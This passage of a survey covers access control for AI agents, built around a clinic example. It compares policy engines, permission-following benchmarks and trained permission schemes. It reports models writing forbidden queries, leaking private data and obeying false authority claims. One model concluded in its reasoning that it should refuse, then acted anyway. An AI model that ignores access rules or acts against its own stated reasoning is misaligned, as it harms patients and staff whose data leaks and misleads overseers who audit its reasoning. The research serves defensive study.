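MAPL does better than EPAL on the four properties. Combining two policies produces another policy of the form (*R*, *D*, *C*), so the language is closed, and denials always override permissions, so it is consistent. Local reasoning works for denials, which take effect whatever the other layers contain, but not for permissions, which any other layer can cancel. Safety depends on how the clinic names its records, because MAPL compares the name of the requested resource with patterns. A denial for "amina/mental-health" would not by itself stop a request for "amina/full-chart".

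The design also lets administrators add checks, including ones that ask a language model whether a request looks dangerous. These checks run after the fixed rules and can only refuse requests that those rules allow. A mistaken model could therefore block a legitimate request, but it could not grant access to a record that the fixed rules protect.

Delegation works the same way. A helper agent can use only the permissions that it holds itself and that the delegating agent grants it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for placing controls around agents, also intersects authority when one agent passes work to another.

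Rajagopalan and Rao tested their wider system, which includes MAPL, on 174 cases covering 11 attack patterns. It stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate operations. But the tests focused on attacks, so they don't show how well MAPL handles legitimate exceptions like Dr Chen's.

MAPL bans overrides because a single one would make the theorems false. For emergencies, administrators instead create temporary groups with an expiry time, and the group's policy combines with the others by intersection as usual. In an example in the paper's appendix, an emergency policy lasts two hours, requires approval from the chief information security officer and extends the company's base policy. Because it extends the base policy, it cannot lift that policy's denials, so stored credentials, which the base policy blocks, remain blocked throughout the emergency.

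A temporary group can still help when the obstacle is in a lower layer. Suppose the clinic's base policy let doctors read any chart, and each team's policy narrowed this to the team's own patients. A doctor who joined an emergency group directly under the base would escape the team's restriction for two hours. This would not help Dr Chen, because MAPL also intersects the caller's policies with those of the resource, and the rule that reserves the notes for Dr Berg is part of the notes' own policy. Whoever writes that rule would have to anticipate emergencies and open the notes to members of the emergency group as well as Dr Berg.

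MAPL treats a missing policy as adding no constraints, like a layer that allows everything and denies nothing. The theorem therefore implies that removing a layer can only widen access or leave it unchanged. If someone deletes the policy for Amina's notes or files it under the wrong name, the engine reports no conflict, and any doctor whom the remaining layers permit can read the notes. The clinic could reduce this risk by making the engine refuse access to any clinical record that has no policy of its own.

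Rajagopalan and Rao argue that inheritance reduces the number of rules someone has to write. A clinic with *M* people and *N* resources might otherwise need *M* × *N* separate rules, but they estimate that MAPL needs roughly log *M* + *N* policies. The logarithm understates how many policies someone has to write, because it counts only the levels of the organisation above one person. A company of 1,000 people in groups of ten has three such levels but 111 groups (100 teams, 10 departments and the company itself), and each group might need its own policy. The total is still far below *M* × *N*, though the saving shrinks as individual exceptions like Amina's accumulate.

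### AgenticRei: rules about which rule prevails

By contrast, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows overrides. In this system, AgenticRei, a policy author can state that one named rule prevails over another. "Deontic" refers to the logic of duty and permission. The policy language has four basic kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation waives an obligation but does not lift a prohibition, because that requires a permission of higher priority.

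Their main example concerns exports of regulated data.

1. The organisation prohibits every agent from exporting a regulated dataset.
2. Another rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority, which the policy identifies by name.
3. A priority rule ranks that permission above the prohibition.

When an agent with the right credential requests an export, the permission and the prohibition both apply, but the priority rule favours the permission, so the engine allows the export. If the credential comes from any other issuer, the software discards it before the request reaches the engine, so only the prohibition applies and the engine refuses. The engine also refuses a request if no rule covers it, or if the engine fails or runs out of time. A missing permission therefore blocks an action in AgenticRei, whereas in MAPL the remaining layers decide if one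 is missing. In both systems, a missing prohibition is still dangerous if a broader permission covers the request.

In the example, one policy contains the prohibition, the exception, the ranking and the identity of the person whose approval counts. The system logs which rule it applied, so an auditor can later find out why an export went ahead. An engine with a flat list of rules could give the same answers using the single rule "no agent may export regulated data without a credential from the compliance authority", so Joshi and colleagues overstate the difference in outcomes when they say that such an engine cannot express this policy. The advantage of a separate ranking is that different people can write the prohibition and the exception without editing each other's rules. In engines where a denial always overrides a permission, as in the Cedar policy language, the exception has to be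 written into the prohibition.

The prototype only simulates the credential check. It compares the issuer's name with the list of trusted issuers but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so the example shows how the rules interact when a credential is genuine, not that a forged one would be rejected. Joshi and colleagues were still connecting the prototype to agent software in commercial use. In early measurements, each decision took under 10 milliseconds.

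A second example, about payments, shows the difference between an override and a waiver. The policy prohibits a payments agent from making high-value transactions by itself. Treasury approval overrides the prohibition, but the permission it gives carries an obligation to report the transaction to the US authorities. If the other party is in a class exempt from the reporting law, a dispensation waives this obligation, but the transaction still needs treasury approval.

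The clinic could handle Dr Chen's access in the same way. It would rank the emergency permission above the rule for Amina's notes and attach an obligation to send the access for review. It could also require him to inform Dr Berg, with a dispensation when Dr Berg had called him in. The agent would get the notes at once. AgenticRei registers the obligation, tracks its deadline and raises an alert if nobody meets it, but it cannot make a person do the review. If overrides were as frequent as in the Norwegian hospitals, the alerts could go unread for lack of time, as other logs do.

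AgenticRei can also extend a general rule to new kinds of record. A rule prohibits access to "protected health information", and a separate hierarchy lists the types of record that count as such. If someone adds "genetic test result" to the hierarchy, the prohibition covers it without any change to the rule. The protection depends on how each record is classified, so if a clerk files a genetic test as a general document, the prohibition would not cover it.

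### Who may set the priorities

Priorities raise the question of who may set them, which MAPL avoids. In MAPL the clinic can let any team add a layer, because a carelessly written layer can at worst block too much. In a system with priorities, a team that can rank rules can put its own permission above the organisation's prohibition. Joshi and colleagues want subordinate authorities to extend a parent's rules without overriding them, and they list a formal method for this as an open problem. They also acknowledge that their language has no way to check a policy for conflicts before it is used. Such checks would help because a hundred rules make 4,950 pairs that could need ranking, and careless rankings can run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

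Giving each rule a numerical priority keeps rules from overriding each other in a circle. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company SuperAgentX AI, combines such priorities with three possible decisions: allow, deny, and approve, which pauses the agent until a person consents. The formal part of the proposal resolves conflicts by comparing priority first, then the decision (deny beats approve, and approve beats allow), then specificity, then policy version. If no rule matches, the engine denies the request.

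The proposal is inconsistent about cases like Dr Chen's. Under the formal ordering, an emergency rule with priority 10 overrides a record rule with priority 5, so he gets the notes. Under the later description of the policy language, which doesn't mention priority, a request that matches both an "allow" and a "deny" is denied, so he doesn't get them. Two programmers could both follow the document and build engines that make different decisions.

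Specificity matters less than its place in the list suggests. The engine considers it only after comparing the rules' decisions, so it can only be used to choose between rules that reach the same decision. It might determine whether a department head or a system administrator must approve a deletion, but it can never turn a denial into a permission.

The clinic could use the "approve" decision as a compromise. Suppose the record rule required anyone other than Dr Berg to get approval, instead of denying them access, and both rules had equal priority. "Approve" would then override the emergency rule's "allow", and the agent would wait for someone to consent. A person would judge the request before the disclosure instead of after it, but Dr Chen would have to wait during an emergency, which is the delay a break-the-glass rule exists to prevent.

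### Combining scores instead of verdicts

All these systems give a definite answer for each rule. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose that each policy instead return the probability that the agent's next action would violate it. The policy can take into account the agent's identity, its earlier steps, the proposed action and a shared record of what other agents have done, so sending an email can be judged more likely to violate a policy once the agent has read a chart. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

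If the policies return scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the engine combines them as

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Each factor (1 − *p*) is the chance of not violating one policy. Multiplying these factors gives the chance of violating none, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of violating at least one. Depending on *v*, the engine allows the action, pauses it for a warning or human approval, or blocks it and ends the task.

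If every score is either 0 or 1, this formula is deny-overrides for prohibitions, because a single score of 1 makes the product zero and *v* equal to 1, whatever the other policies return. The formula also has no term for a permission that offsets a prohibition, so if the policy for Amina's notes returns 1 for Dr Chen, the emergency rule cannot lower *v*. The exception again has to go inside the record policy, which could return 0 when the shared record shows a declared emergency or an earlier step shows that a person approved.

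Intermediate scores behave differently because they accumulate across layers. Suppose twenty layers each return 0.05 for an email that Dr Lind's agent wants to send. The combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If the clinic blocks anything above 0.5, the email fails, although each layer's score implies a 95% chance that it is acceptable. With thirteen such layers, the score would be 0.49 and the email would go through, but a fourteenth would raise the score to 0.51. A privacy official who adds one mild rule could therefore block a whole class of routine emails, even though no single rule would explain the block.

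When Kaptein and colleagues introduce the formula, they say that the score does not grow artificially with the number of policies. But they later acknowledge, among the open problems, that many low scores can together block an action that no policy would block alone. They recommend running each new policy in a mode that only records its scores, and comparing the results with past tasks before letting it block anything.

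The figure of 0.64 also assumes that the violations are independent, but violations of layers in the same policy are often related. If all twenty layers depend on the same fact, such as whether an address is outside the clinic, the chance that the email violates at least one of them could be as low as 0.05. If the violations never coincide, it could be as high as 1.

The individual numbers are uncertain too. In the software that Kaptein and colleagues describe, a score indicates how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated it against actual violations. One of their sample policies sets a score whenever the agent sends something outside the organisation. The score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, divided by the maximum on the scale. If the clinic rated psychiatric notes 4 out of 5, an agent that had opened them would score 0.8 on every later outside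 email in that task, including one that listed only Amina's heart medication. That score can help decide which emails a person should look at first, but it is not an 80% probability of a violation, and multiplying it with other such scores does not produce a probability either.

Besanson's framework distinguishes hard, soft and escalation constraints. Hard constraints block an action before or while it happens. Soft constraints allow milder responses, such as slowing the agent down, and can be applied after the action is complete. Escalation constraints send the decision to a person while the action can still be prevented or reversed. Besanson argues that a finite penalty cannot generally replace a hard constraint. For example, if an agent had to disclose a note to finish a task, and lost 10 points for disclosing it but earned 12 for finishing, disclosure would still be its best option.

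Besanson simulated a purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The system committed no hard violations as long as its tests identified them exactly. When Besanson introduced errors into the tests or the enforcement, violations increased with those errors. Similarly, a hard rule about emergencies would be only as reliable as the clinic's record of when an emergency began and ended.

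## Experiments in which the agent is told the rules

Instead of using a policy engine, the clinic could write its policy into the model's prompt, or write nothing and rely on the model to decide correctly what a cardiologist should receive. Researchers have measured how often models make the wrong decision in both situations. A wrong decision means the model misapplied the rule if the prompt contains an exact one, but otherwise the model may be applying a different standard of what is proper.

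### Permissions listed in the prompt

OrgAccess, released in May 2025, was an early benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for this problem. It covered 40 types of permission selected with industry professionals, including budget limits, regional restrictions and access for outside vendors. The model received a user's permissions and a request, and had to answer "full access", "partial access" or "rejected". Easy questions involved one permission, medium questions three and hard questions five.

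Scores fell as permissions accumulated. On requests it should have rejected, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.74 on the easy set, 0.68 on the medium set and 0.27 on the hard set.

F1 combines two measures, precision and recall. Suppose the clinic's agent ought to refuse ten requests. It refuses eight, and six of those are among the ten. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, because a quarter of its refusals were mistaken. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.6, because it missed four requests that it should have refused. The formula is

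F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.67 here. A perfect score is 1, and a low value on either measure pulls the result down.

GPT-4.1's score of 0.27 is hard to interpret, because random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. Ten smaller models got only 13% to 22% of the hard questions right, which is also below chance. Such low scores suggest that the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. The models may have been wrong, since they often chose "partial" when the key had a different answer, but the key may also contain errors. A fairly small model, Mistral Small 3.1, generated most of the questions and answers, and reviewers had to correct or replace the explanations for about 750 of the 20,000 hard questions. OrgAccess therefore provides better evidence that interacting permissions make the task harder than it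 does about how often a strong model would make mistakes in a real office.

### Database questions with an exact answer

Databases allow a stricter test, because software can work out the right decision. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections, Spider and BIRD, which pair English questions with correct queries in SQL, the standard database language. Each database had four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables. A program compared the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions and labelled the request "permit" or "deny". The model received the question, a description of the database and the exact permissions, and had to write the query or reply "Access Denied".

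OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.80 for refusals on Spider and 0.70 on BIRD. On BIRD it answered 24% of the requests it should have refused, and 35% of its refusals were mistaken.

Klisura and colleagues then used one model call to write the query and a second to check it against the policy. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose to 0.88 on Spider and 0.85 on BIRD. The weakest model, Mistral-7B, improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87 on Spider. With the extra check, GPT-4o-mini answered only about 5% of the forbidden requests on BIRD, but more than a fifth of its refusals were still mistaken.

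Longer and more detailed policies lowered the scores. In one single-step test on BIRD, F1 was 0.81 with short policies and 0.63 with long ones. In the two-step version, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.69. This is a problem for layered policies because every layer adds text to the prompt. The clinic could reduce the problem by sending the model only the rules that apply to the current user, but software would then have to select those rules correctly.

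The model that checked the queries repeated a check that ordinary software had already done to produce the answer key. Once a request is in SQL, the database can compare its columns with a list of permissions, which needs no judgement. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, accept that the database should keep enforcing the rules. They study what happens before that check, because a blocked query still leaves the user without an answer, and a wrongly refused request never reaches the database.

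Their test included newer models and 21,502 combinations of a question and a role. It used Spider, BIRD and the harder LiveSQLBench, which includes requests to change data. A language model generated the roles and permissions, and four people with database expertise reviewed them. The prompt again contained the exact policy. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the violation rate, the percentage of all requests for which the model wrote a query the policy did not allow. The second is over-blocking, the percentage of all requests the model wrongly refused.

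| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 0.9 | 35.3 / 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7 / 0.1 | 65.1 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 0.3 |

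GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o-mini on Spider, but it broke the policy on 17.8% of the LiveSQLBench requests. About three quarters of those requests called for a refusal, so it could have failed on nearly a quarter of the forbidden ones. Snowflake-R1-7b, a model specialised for writing SQL, almost never refused. Its 65% violation rate on BIRD matches the share of requests it should have refused.

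Many of these violations would not have exposed any forbidden data. Fei and Yang count a violation whenever the model answers a question it should have refused, even if its query uses only permitted columns. Suppose the billing clerk asks how many patients take antidepressants, and the agent, which may not read prescriptions, counts consultations instead. The answer is wrong, but it reveals no prescription data. On BIRD, about 65% of the violations by GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, were of this type.

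When Fei and Yang removed every mention of the forbidden columns from the prompt in tests on BIRD, the violation rates of several weaker models fell, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It answered more questions that it should have refused, and it more often guessed the names of hidden columns correctly. Leaving a column out of the prompt therefore doesn't protect it unless the database also blocks the query.

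Other changes to the prompt were no more dependable. Adding worked examples improved one model's handling of the rules and worsened another's. Fine-tuning (further training) on roles cut violations but made models refuse many legitimate requests. Snowflake-R1-7b often correctly concluded in its written reasoning that it should refuse, then wrote a query anyway, so an audit of the reasoning alone would miss those violations.

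The same weakness appears when the policy covers tools instead of columns. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models in adversarial scenarios, including some where a user claims to be the chief financial officer and demands an override. Even when the prompt listed the permitted tools, the models chose unauthorised ones in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model.

### Workplace tasks with no stated rule

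Most office disclosures have no list of permitted columns. CI-Work, by Fu and colleagues, gives the agent no explicit rule, to test whether it can work out the right norm itself. In each of its 125 tasks, an employee asks an agent to gather material and send it to a superior, a subordinate, a colleague, another part of the organisation or an outsider. The material contains four essential entries and four sensitive ones, such as salary details, draft contracts, a negotiating limit or office gossip. The agent has to use the roles and the task to work out which entries are essential and which are sensitive.

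CI-Work uses three measures:

- Leakage is the share of sensitive entries that the final message discloses.
- Violation records whether the message discloses any sensitive entry at all.
- Conveyance is the share of essential entries that the message includes.

To see how leakage and violation differ, suppose Dr Lind's agent writes four emails, each drawing on four essential and four sensitive entries. One email reveals a single sensitive entry and the others reveal none. Leakage is 1 out of 16 sensitive entries, or about 6%, while the violation rate is 1 out of 4 emails, or 25%. If that email revealed all four of its sensitive entries, leakage would rise to 25% and the violation rate would not change.

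Fu and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows five of them, including those with the lowest and highest violation rates.

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 (Grok-4 in the paper's appendix) | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

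GPT-5's leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. If each sensitive entry had an independent 11.2% chance of being disclosed, about 38% of the messages would have contained at least one. Only 28% did, and those messages revealed an average of 1.6 of their four sensitive entries. A clinic could therefore learn more from finding out which kinds of message leak than from the average rate.

More useful agents tended to leak more. Conveyance correlated with leakage at 0.40 and with violation at 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Conveyance therefore accounts for only about 16% of the variation in leakage, so agents can be useful without leaking a lot. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 conveyed almost the same share of essential entries, but Qwen's violation rate was twice as high. DeepSeek-R1's low violation rate is less impressive because the model also left out nearly half of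 what the recipient needed.

The violation rate also varied with the recipient's position. GPT-4.1 committed a violation in 43% of messages to superiors, 12% of messages to subordinates and 8% of messages to outsiders. Across all the models, messages to superiors leaked significantly more than messages to subordinates. An agent in the clinic might therefore be careful in an email to another hospital but still disclose too much in a report to the medical director.

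Fu and colleagues also tested several changes that might be expected to help or harm:

- **Model size.** Among three versions of GPT-4.1, larger ones conveyed more of the essential material and also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long documents, while large ones put the user's instructions ahead of unstated norms. The test did not separate these explanations.
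- **Reasoning effort.** Letting GPT-5 reason for longer reduced leakage and violations slightly and barely changed conveyance.
- **User pressure.** Violations rose when the user stressed the task's importance and asked GPT-5 to be thorough. When the user also listed places to look, the violation rate nearly doubled. Conveyance fell under pressure, so the user got a worse message as well as a less private one.
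- **Amount of material.** As the number of entries of each kind rose from one to twelve, GPT-5 committed more violations but leaked a smaller share of the sensitive entries. With more entries, it had more chances to disclose at least one.

The result on user pressure is the most worrying for ordinary work because neither form of pressure is malicious. Dr Lind could easily write, "Please be thorough, and check the notes and my messages." A clinic that tested its agent only with short, neutral requests would probably underestimate how often it leaks sensitive data.

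Instructions about privacy reduced violations but also lowered conveyance. A general request to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3% and conveyance from 93% to 81%. Asking the model to consider the sender, the recipient and the suitability of each entry cut violations to 22.1% and conveyance to 85%. Neither instruction named a forbidden item, so these results don't show how GPT-5 would handle a precise rule such as "leave out Dr Berg's notes". *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a more elaborate version of this idea, in which the agent plans ahead by considering who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. Privacy failures at individual steps fell by between 53% and 80%, but the agent also became less useful, by an amount that depended on the model.

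### Plainly sensitive data and broad legal duties

If the clinic does not state a rule, it needs to know which kinds of data the model will protect without one. AgentCIScope, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) released in October, has 936 tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has a list of protected facts and the people who should not receive them, based on seven privacy laws, but the agent does not see the list or the laws.

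In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating an engineering manager on job candidates. She wants it to be complete and to keep the source's wording for anything that affects a candidate's standing. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a background-check note about one candidate's old misdemeanour. The manager was supposed to receive the candidate's hiring status and qualifications but not the note.

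Guo and colleagues tested twelve combinations of eight models and four agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, revealing at least one protected fact in 32.5% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in a framework called OpenClaw, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4% in Google's framework. All twelve agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so their ability to do the work did not explain the differences in leak rates. The framework explained some of the differences, because Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw.

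A single successful run was also weak evidence of safety. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks when it attempted each task five times. A clinic that tested an agent only once on each routine job could miss similar leaks.

These rates don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions in ways that tend to encourage disclosure and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The trial agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the selection may also have favoured tasks that are especially hard for OpenAI's models.

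Agents most often violated FERPA, the US law on education records. They also often violated three broad GDPR articles, which require a lawful basis for processing, limit processing to authorised instructions, and require security measures. Violation rates were lower for HIPAA, the medical confidentiality rules in US disability law, the GDPR's rules on special categories of data, and US rules on credit information. Agents were more careful with plainly sensitive data than with ordinary personal data protected only by a general duty.

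Part of this difference comes from how the benchmark counts violations. A task counts as violating a legal provision if any fact the provision covers leaks, and a broad provision often covers several facts in one task. If every fact had a 30% chance of leaking, a provision that covered one fact would have a 30% violation rate, while one that covered three would have a 66% rate. Leak rates for individual types of fact avoid this problem and show the same pattern. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, compared with 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details.

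Agents leaked preferences and education records most often, but people might accept some of these disclosures. A human reviewer who checked a sample of the protected facts thought that hotel staff could properly receive some of a guest's preferences, and that a scholarship committee might need an applicant's detailed academic record. Part of the high leak rate may therefore reflect an answer key that is stricter than common opinion.

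If a clinic relies on the model's own caution, that caution is likely to fail first on data that looks harmless. An agent might withhold Amina's diagnosis but still mention where she is travelling next month. Sensitivity labels would have to cover such details too, although staff may see less reason to label them.

### When the recipient is another AI agent

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and the description of the recipient can change what a model discloses. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four models personal records and requests for them in 222 invented scenarios from health care, finance, law and company administration. Every prompt contained the same data-governance policy. Only the output format and the sentence about the recipient changed. The prompt described the recipient as either a human user of a secure portal or an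 automated AI agent, and the model replied in plain text or in JSON, a structured format that software can read.

In plain text, 83.3% of responses to the human and 94.8% of responses to the AI agent leaked personal data. In JSON, the rates were 82.6% and 83.1%. El Yagoubi and colleagues give an example in which a model told the human that it could not share patient identifiers, but sent the AI agent the full record. This example overstates the usual difference, since most responses to the human also leaked data. The scenarios were designed to elicit leaks, and in a separate test without adversarial requests, the leakage rate was 12%.

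The effect was largest where models had leaked less to human recipients. In health care, leakage rose from 59% to 83%. In the company and legal scenarios, it already exceeded 96% with a human recipient, so it could not rise much further.

The cause may be the technical setting rather than the recipient being an AI. In a follow-up test, El Yagoubi and colleagues added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data-processing task. GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the AI agent was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest increase in the main experiment, from 68% to 91%, but no significant effect in the follow-up test.

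JSON is not a reliable safeguard either. Most of its apparent benefit came from Llama, whose leakage to the AI agent fell from 91% in plain text to 60% in JSON. GPT-4o leaked more to the human in JSON (91%) than in plain text (83%).

All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. A clinic whose agent hands work to a billing agent can still test that exchange separately from conversations with staff. It can also have software check the billing agent's identity and permissions before any record leaves the chart system, instead of relying on the model's judgment of the recipient.

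### Who decides what counts as a leak

The database experiments have exact answer keys, but the workplace experiments depend heavily on language models. In CI-Work, GPT-5.2 wrote the entries, simulated the office tools and judged the final messages. Its judgements matched human judgements in 83% to 91% of cases. AgentCIScope used GPT-5.4 to create its tasks and judge them. Its judgements matched human judgements on 92% of 50 sampled tasks, all from one agent.

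Even a low error rate in CI-Work's judge can change violation rates a lot. Each message has four sensitive entries, so if the judge wrongly reported a leak for 5% of the entries an agent withheld, an agent that disclosed nothing would still have a violation rate of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That is higher than DeepSeek-R1's reported 15.8%. Missed leaks would bias the rate downward, and the overall agreement figure doesn't show which kind of error was more common. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain Grok-3's 51%, but they make small differences between models unreliable.

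People also disagree about the norms themselves. Human annotators agreed with CI-Work's essential and sensitive labels 82.5% to 95% of the time, so an agent could satisfy the benchmark and still upset some employees. Guo and colleagues tried to avoid disputed cases by having a language model judge each disclosure from the points of view of someone very protective of privacy, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about it. They kept a fact on the protected list only if all three objected to its disclosure. But one model made all three judgements, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared norm than agreement among three people would be. An organisation can settle such disagreements for its own staff by writing the rule down, as the clinic did for Dr Berg's notes.

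It is less clear how well the newest models would follow such a rule. The database experiments supplied exact rules, but the newest models they tested were from 2025. AgentCIScope tested models from 2026 but did not tell them the rules. GPT-5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini on Spider, so results from 2024 models probably overstate the current problem when the policy is exact and the database is simple.

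Invented data also leaves out one of the hardest cases. CI-Work keeps essential and sensitive entries separate so that each has one correct label, but in a real chart the same fact can be both. Amina's antidepressant appears in her psychiatric notes, which the record layer reserves for Dr Berg. Some antidepressants affect the heart's rhythm, so her cardiologist may need to know about it. A model could flag the conflict, but one of her doctors would have to decide whether to tell the cardiologist, perhaps after asking Amina.

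## Experiments in which access rules are trained into the model

The clinic could train a model on its policy instead of repeating the policy in every prompt. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the model could apply a rule even when the prompt doesn't include it. If the clinic trains the model only on the rule, software can still choose which records to supply with each question, but training it on the records would put sensitive data in the weights themselves.

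### Answering or refusing by role

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to decide requests by job role. They invented two organisations with 20 roles each and assigned every instruction to the lowest role that could use it. Managers inherited the permissions of the people below them. Each instruction then produced four training examples:

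1. The lowest permitted role asks, and the model should answer.
2. That role's manager asks, and the model should answer.
3. A subordinate or someone from another branch asks, and the model should refuse.
4. Someone with a role from outside the organisation asks, and the model should refuse.

Almheiri and colleagues trained small classifiers that only make a decision, chat models that reply "True" or "False", and chat models that write either an answer or a refusal. A small classifier, ModernBERT Large, had the highest accuracy, at 90.0%. The chat models that wrote answers or refusals reached 73% to 85%.

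The models refused nearly 100% of requests from outsiders in most tests, but only about 70% of requests from employees who lacked permission for the requested content. They also often wrongly granted access when a role was malformed, such as "1..2" instead of "1.2".

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how such a model would perform at the clinic. ModernBERT Large granted 18.9% of forbidden requests and refused 4.7% of permitted ones. If the clinic received 1,000 requests, 50 of them forbidden, the model would grant about 9 forbidden requests and refuse about 45 legitimate ones. Its accuracy would be 94.6%, while a program that approved everything would score 95%.

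When users falsely claimed authority, for example by saying they were the chief executive, one model decided correctly 70% of the time. Training on examples of such claims raised its accuracy to 87%.

### Separate components for separate data

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) train a model on the records themselves. They group records that require the same credentials into domains and give each domain its own adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a shared base model. Training on psychiatric notes, for example, changes only the psychiatric adapter.

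When user *u* asks a question, outside software authenticates her and looks up *S*ᵤ, the set of domains she may use. Apart from the shared base model, the answer may depend only on the weights

*W*(*S*ᵤ) = ⋃ *W*ₛ, for every domain *s* in *S*ᵤ

where *W*ₛ stands for the weights trained on domain *s*. If *S*ᵤ excludes psychiatry, the psychiatric adapter plays no part in the answer, however the user words her question. This is a stronger guarantee than a model trained to refuse can give. It still depends on correct authentication and sorting. If a cardiology letter mentions Amina's antidepressant, the cardiology adapter can learn about it.

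Many users need several domains at once, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to provide them:

- **Activate** switches on all the relevant adapters and averages their effects.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' weights into one adapter beforehand.
- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled data for each combination of domains that users need.

Jayaraman and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when the model used adapters for the wrong domains. With Llama 3.1 8B and two domains of general-knowledge questions, the gap was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union. The gaps for Activate and Merge were small because the combined adapters interfered with each other, which gave even authorised users worse answers, and not because forbidden data leaked. Union avoids this interference but can require a lot of training, since ten domains have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible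 combinations. Real organisations would use far fewer, but the researchers acknowledge that their methods don't scale well beyond a handful of domains.

They also tested whether an auditor could use the model's word probabilities to tell the active domain's training text from another domain's. The auditor did so almost perfectly, which they take as evidence that the domains are separate. The result also shows that an adapter retains traces of the text it learned from. Anyone allowed to use the psychiatric adapter might therefore be able to extract facts about any patient whose notes it was trained on. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), which uses secret keys to select adapters, likewise acknowledges that the keys control which adapter answers, but not what it has learned.

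Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, instead combine two models trained on documents with different access levels. For each possible next word, they use an average that stays close to the lower of the two probabilities, such as the harmonic mean. Suppose only one model has learned from Amina's notes. It gives "lithium" a probability of 0.9 as the next word, and the other gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, but the harmonic mean is

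2 × 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.002

The combined model would therefore rarely produce the word. In this example, it would withhold the word from Dr Berg too, so the clinic would need another way to share the fact with people allowed to know it.

### Altering activations by permission level

A third method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and alters its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, assume that a sensitive record is already in the model's context and that outside software supplies the user's permission level. Their method, released in May, works as follows:

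1. Run the same question and record through the model with and without an instruction describing a permission level, and measure how the activations differ.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the difference. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions captured 80% of the variation.
3. Train a small adjustment for each permission level, confined to a small set of such directions.
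4. Apply the adjustment for the user's level while the model writes its answer.

If *h* is an activation, the adjusted version for permission level *k* is

*h*′ = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*ψ*ₖ(*Rh*) − *Rh*)

Here *R* extracts the part of *h* related to permissions, *ψ*ₖ adjusts that part, and *Rᵀ* converts the change back to the original dimensions. The number *α* sets the strength of the change, and about 0.5 worked best. Stronger changes also suppressed information the user was allowed to have.

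Sun and colleagues tested the method on about 16,000 documents from a simulated medical administration system, using four roles with four permission levels each. F1 in the table measures how well the answers reproduced the permitted facts.

| Model | Control | Answers that leaked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
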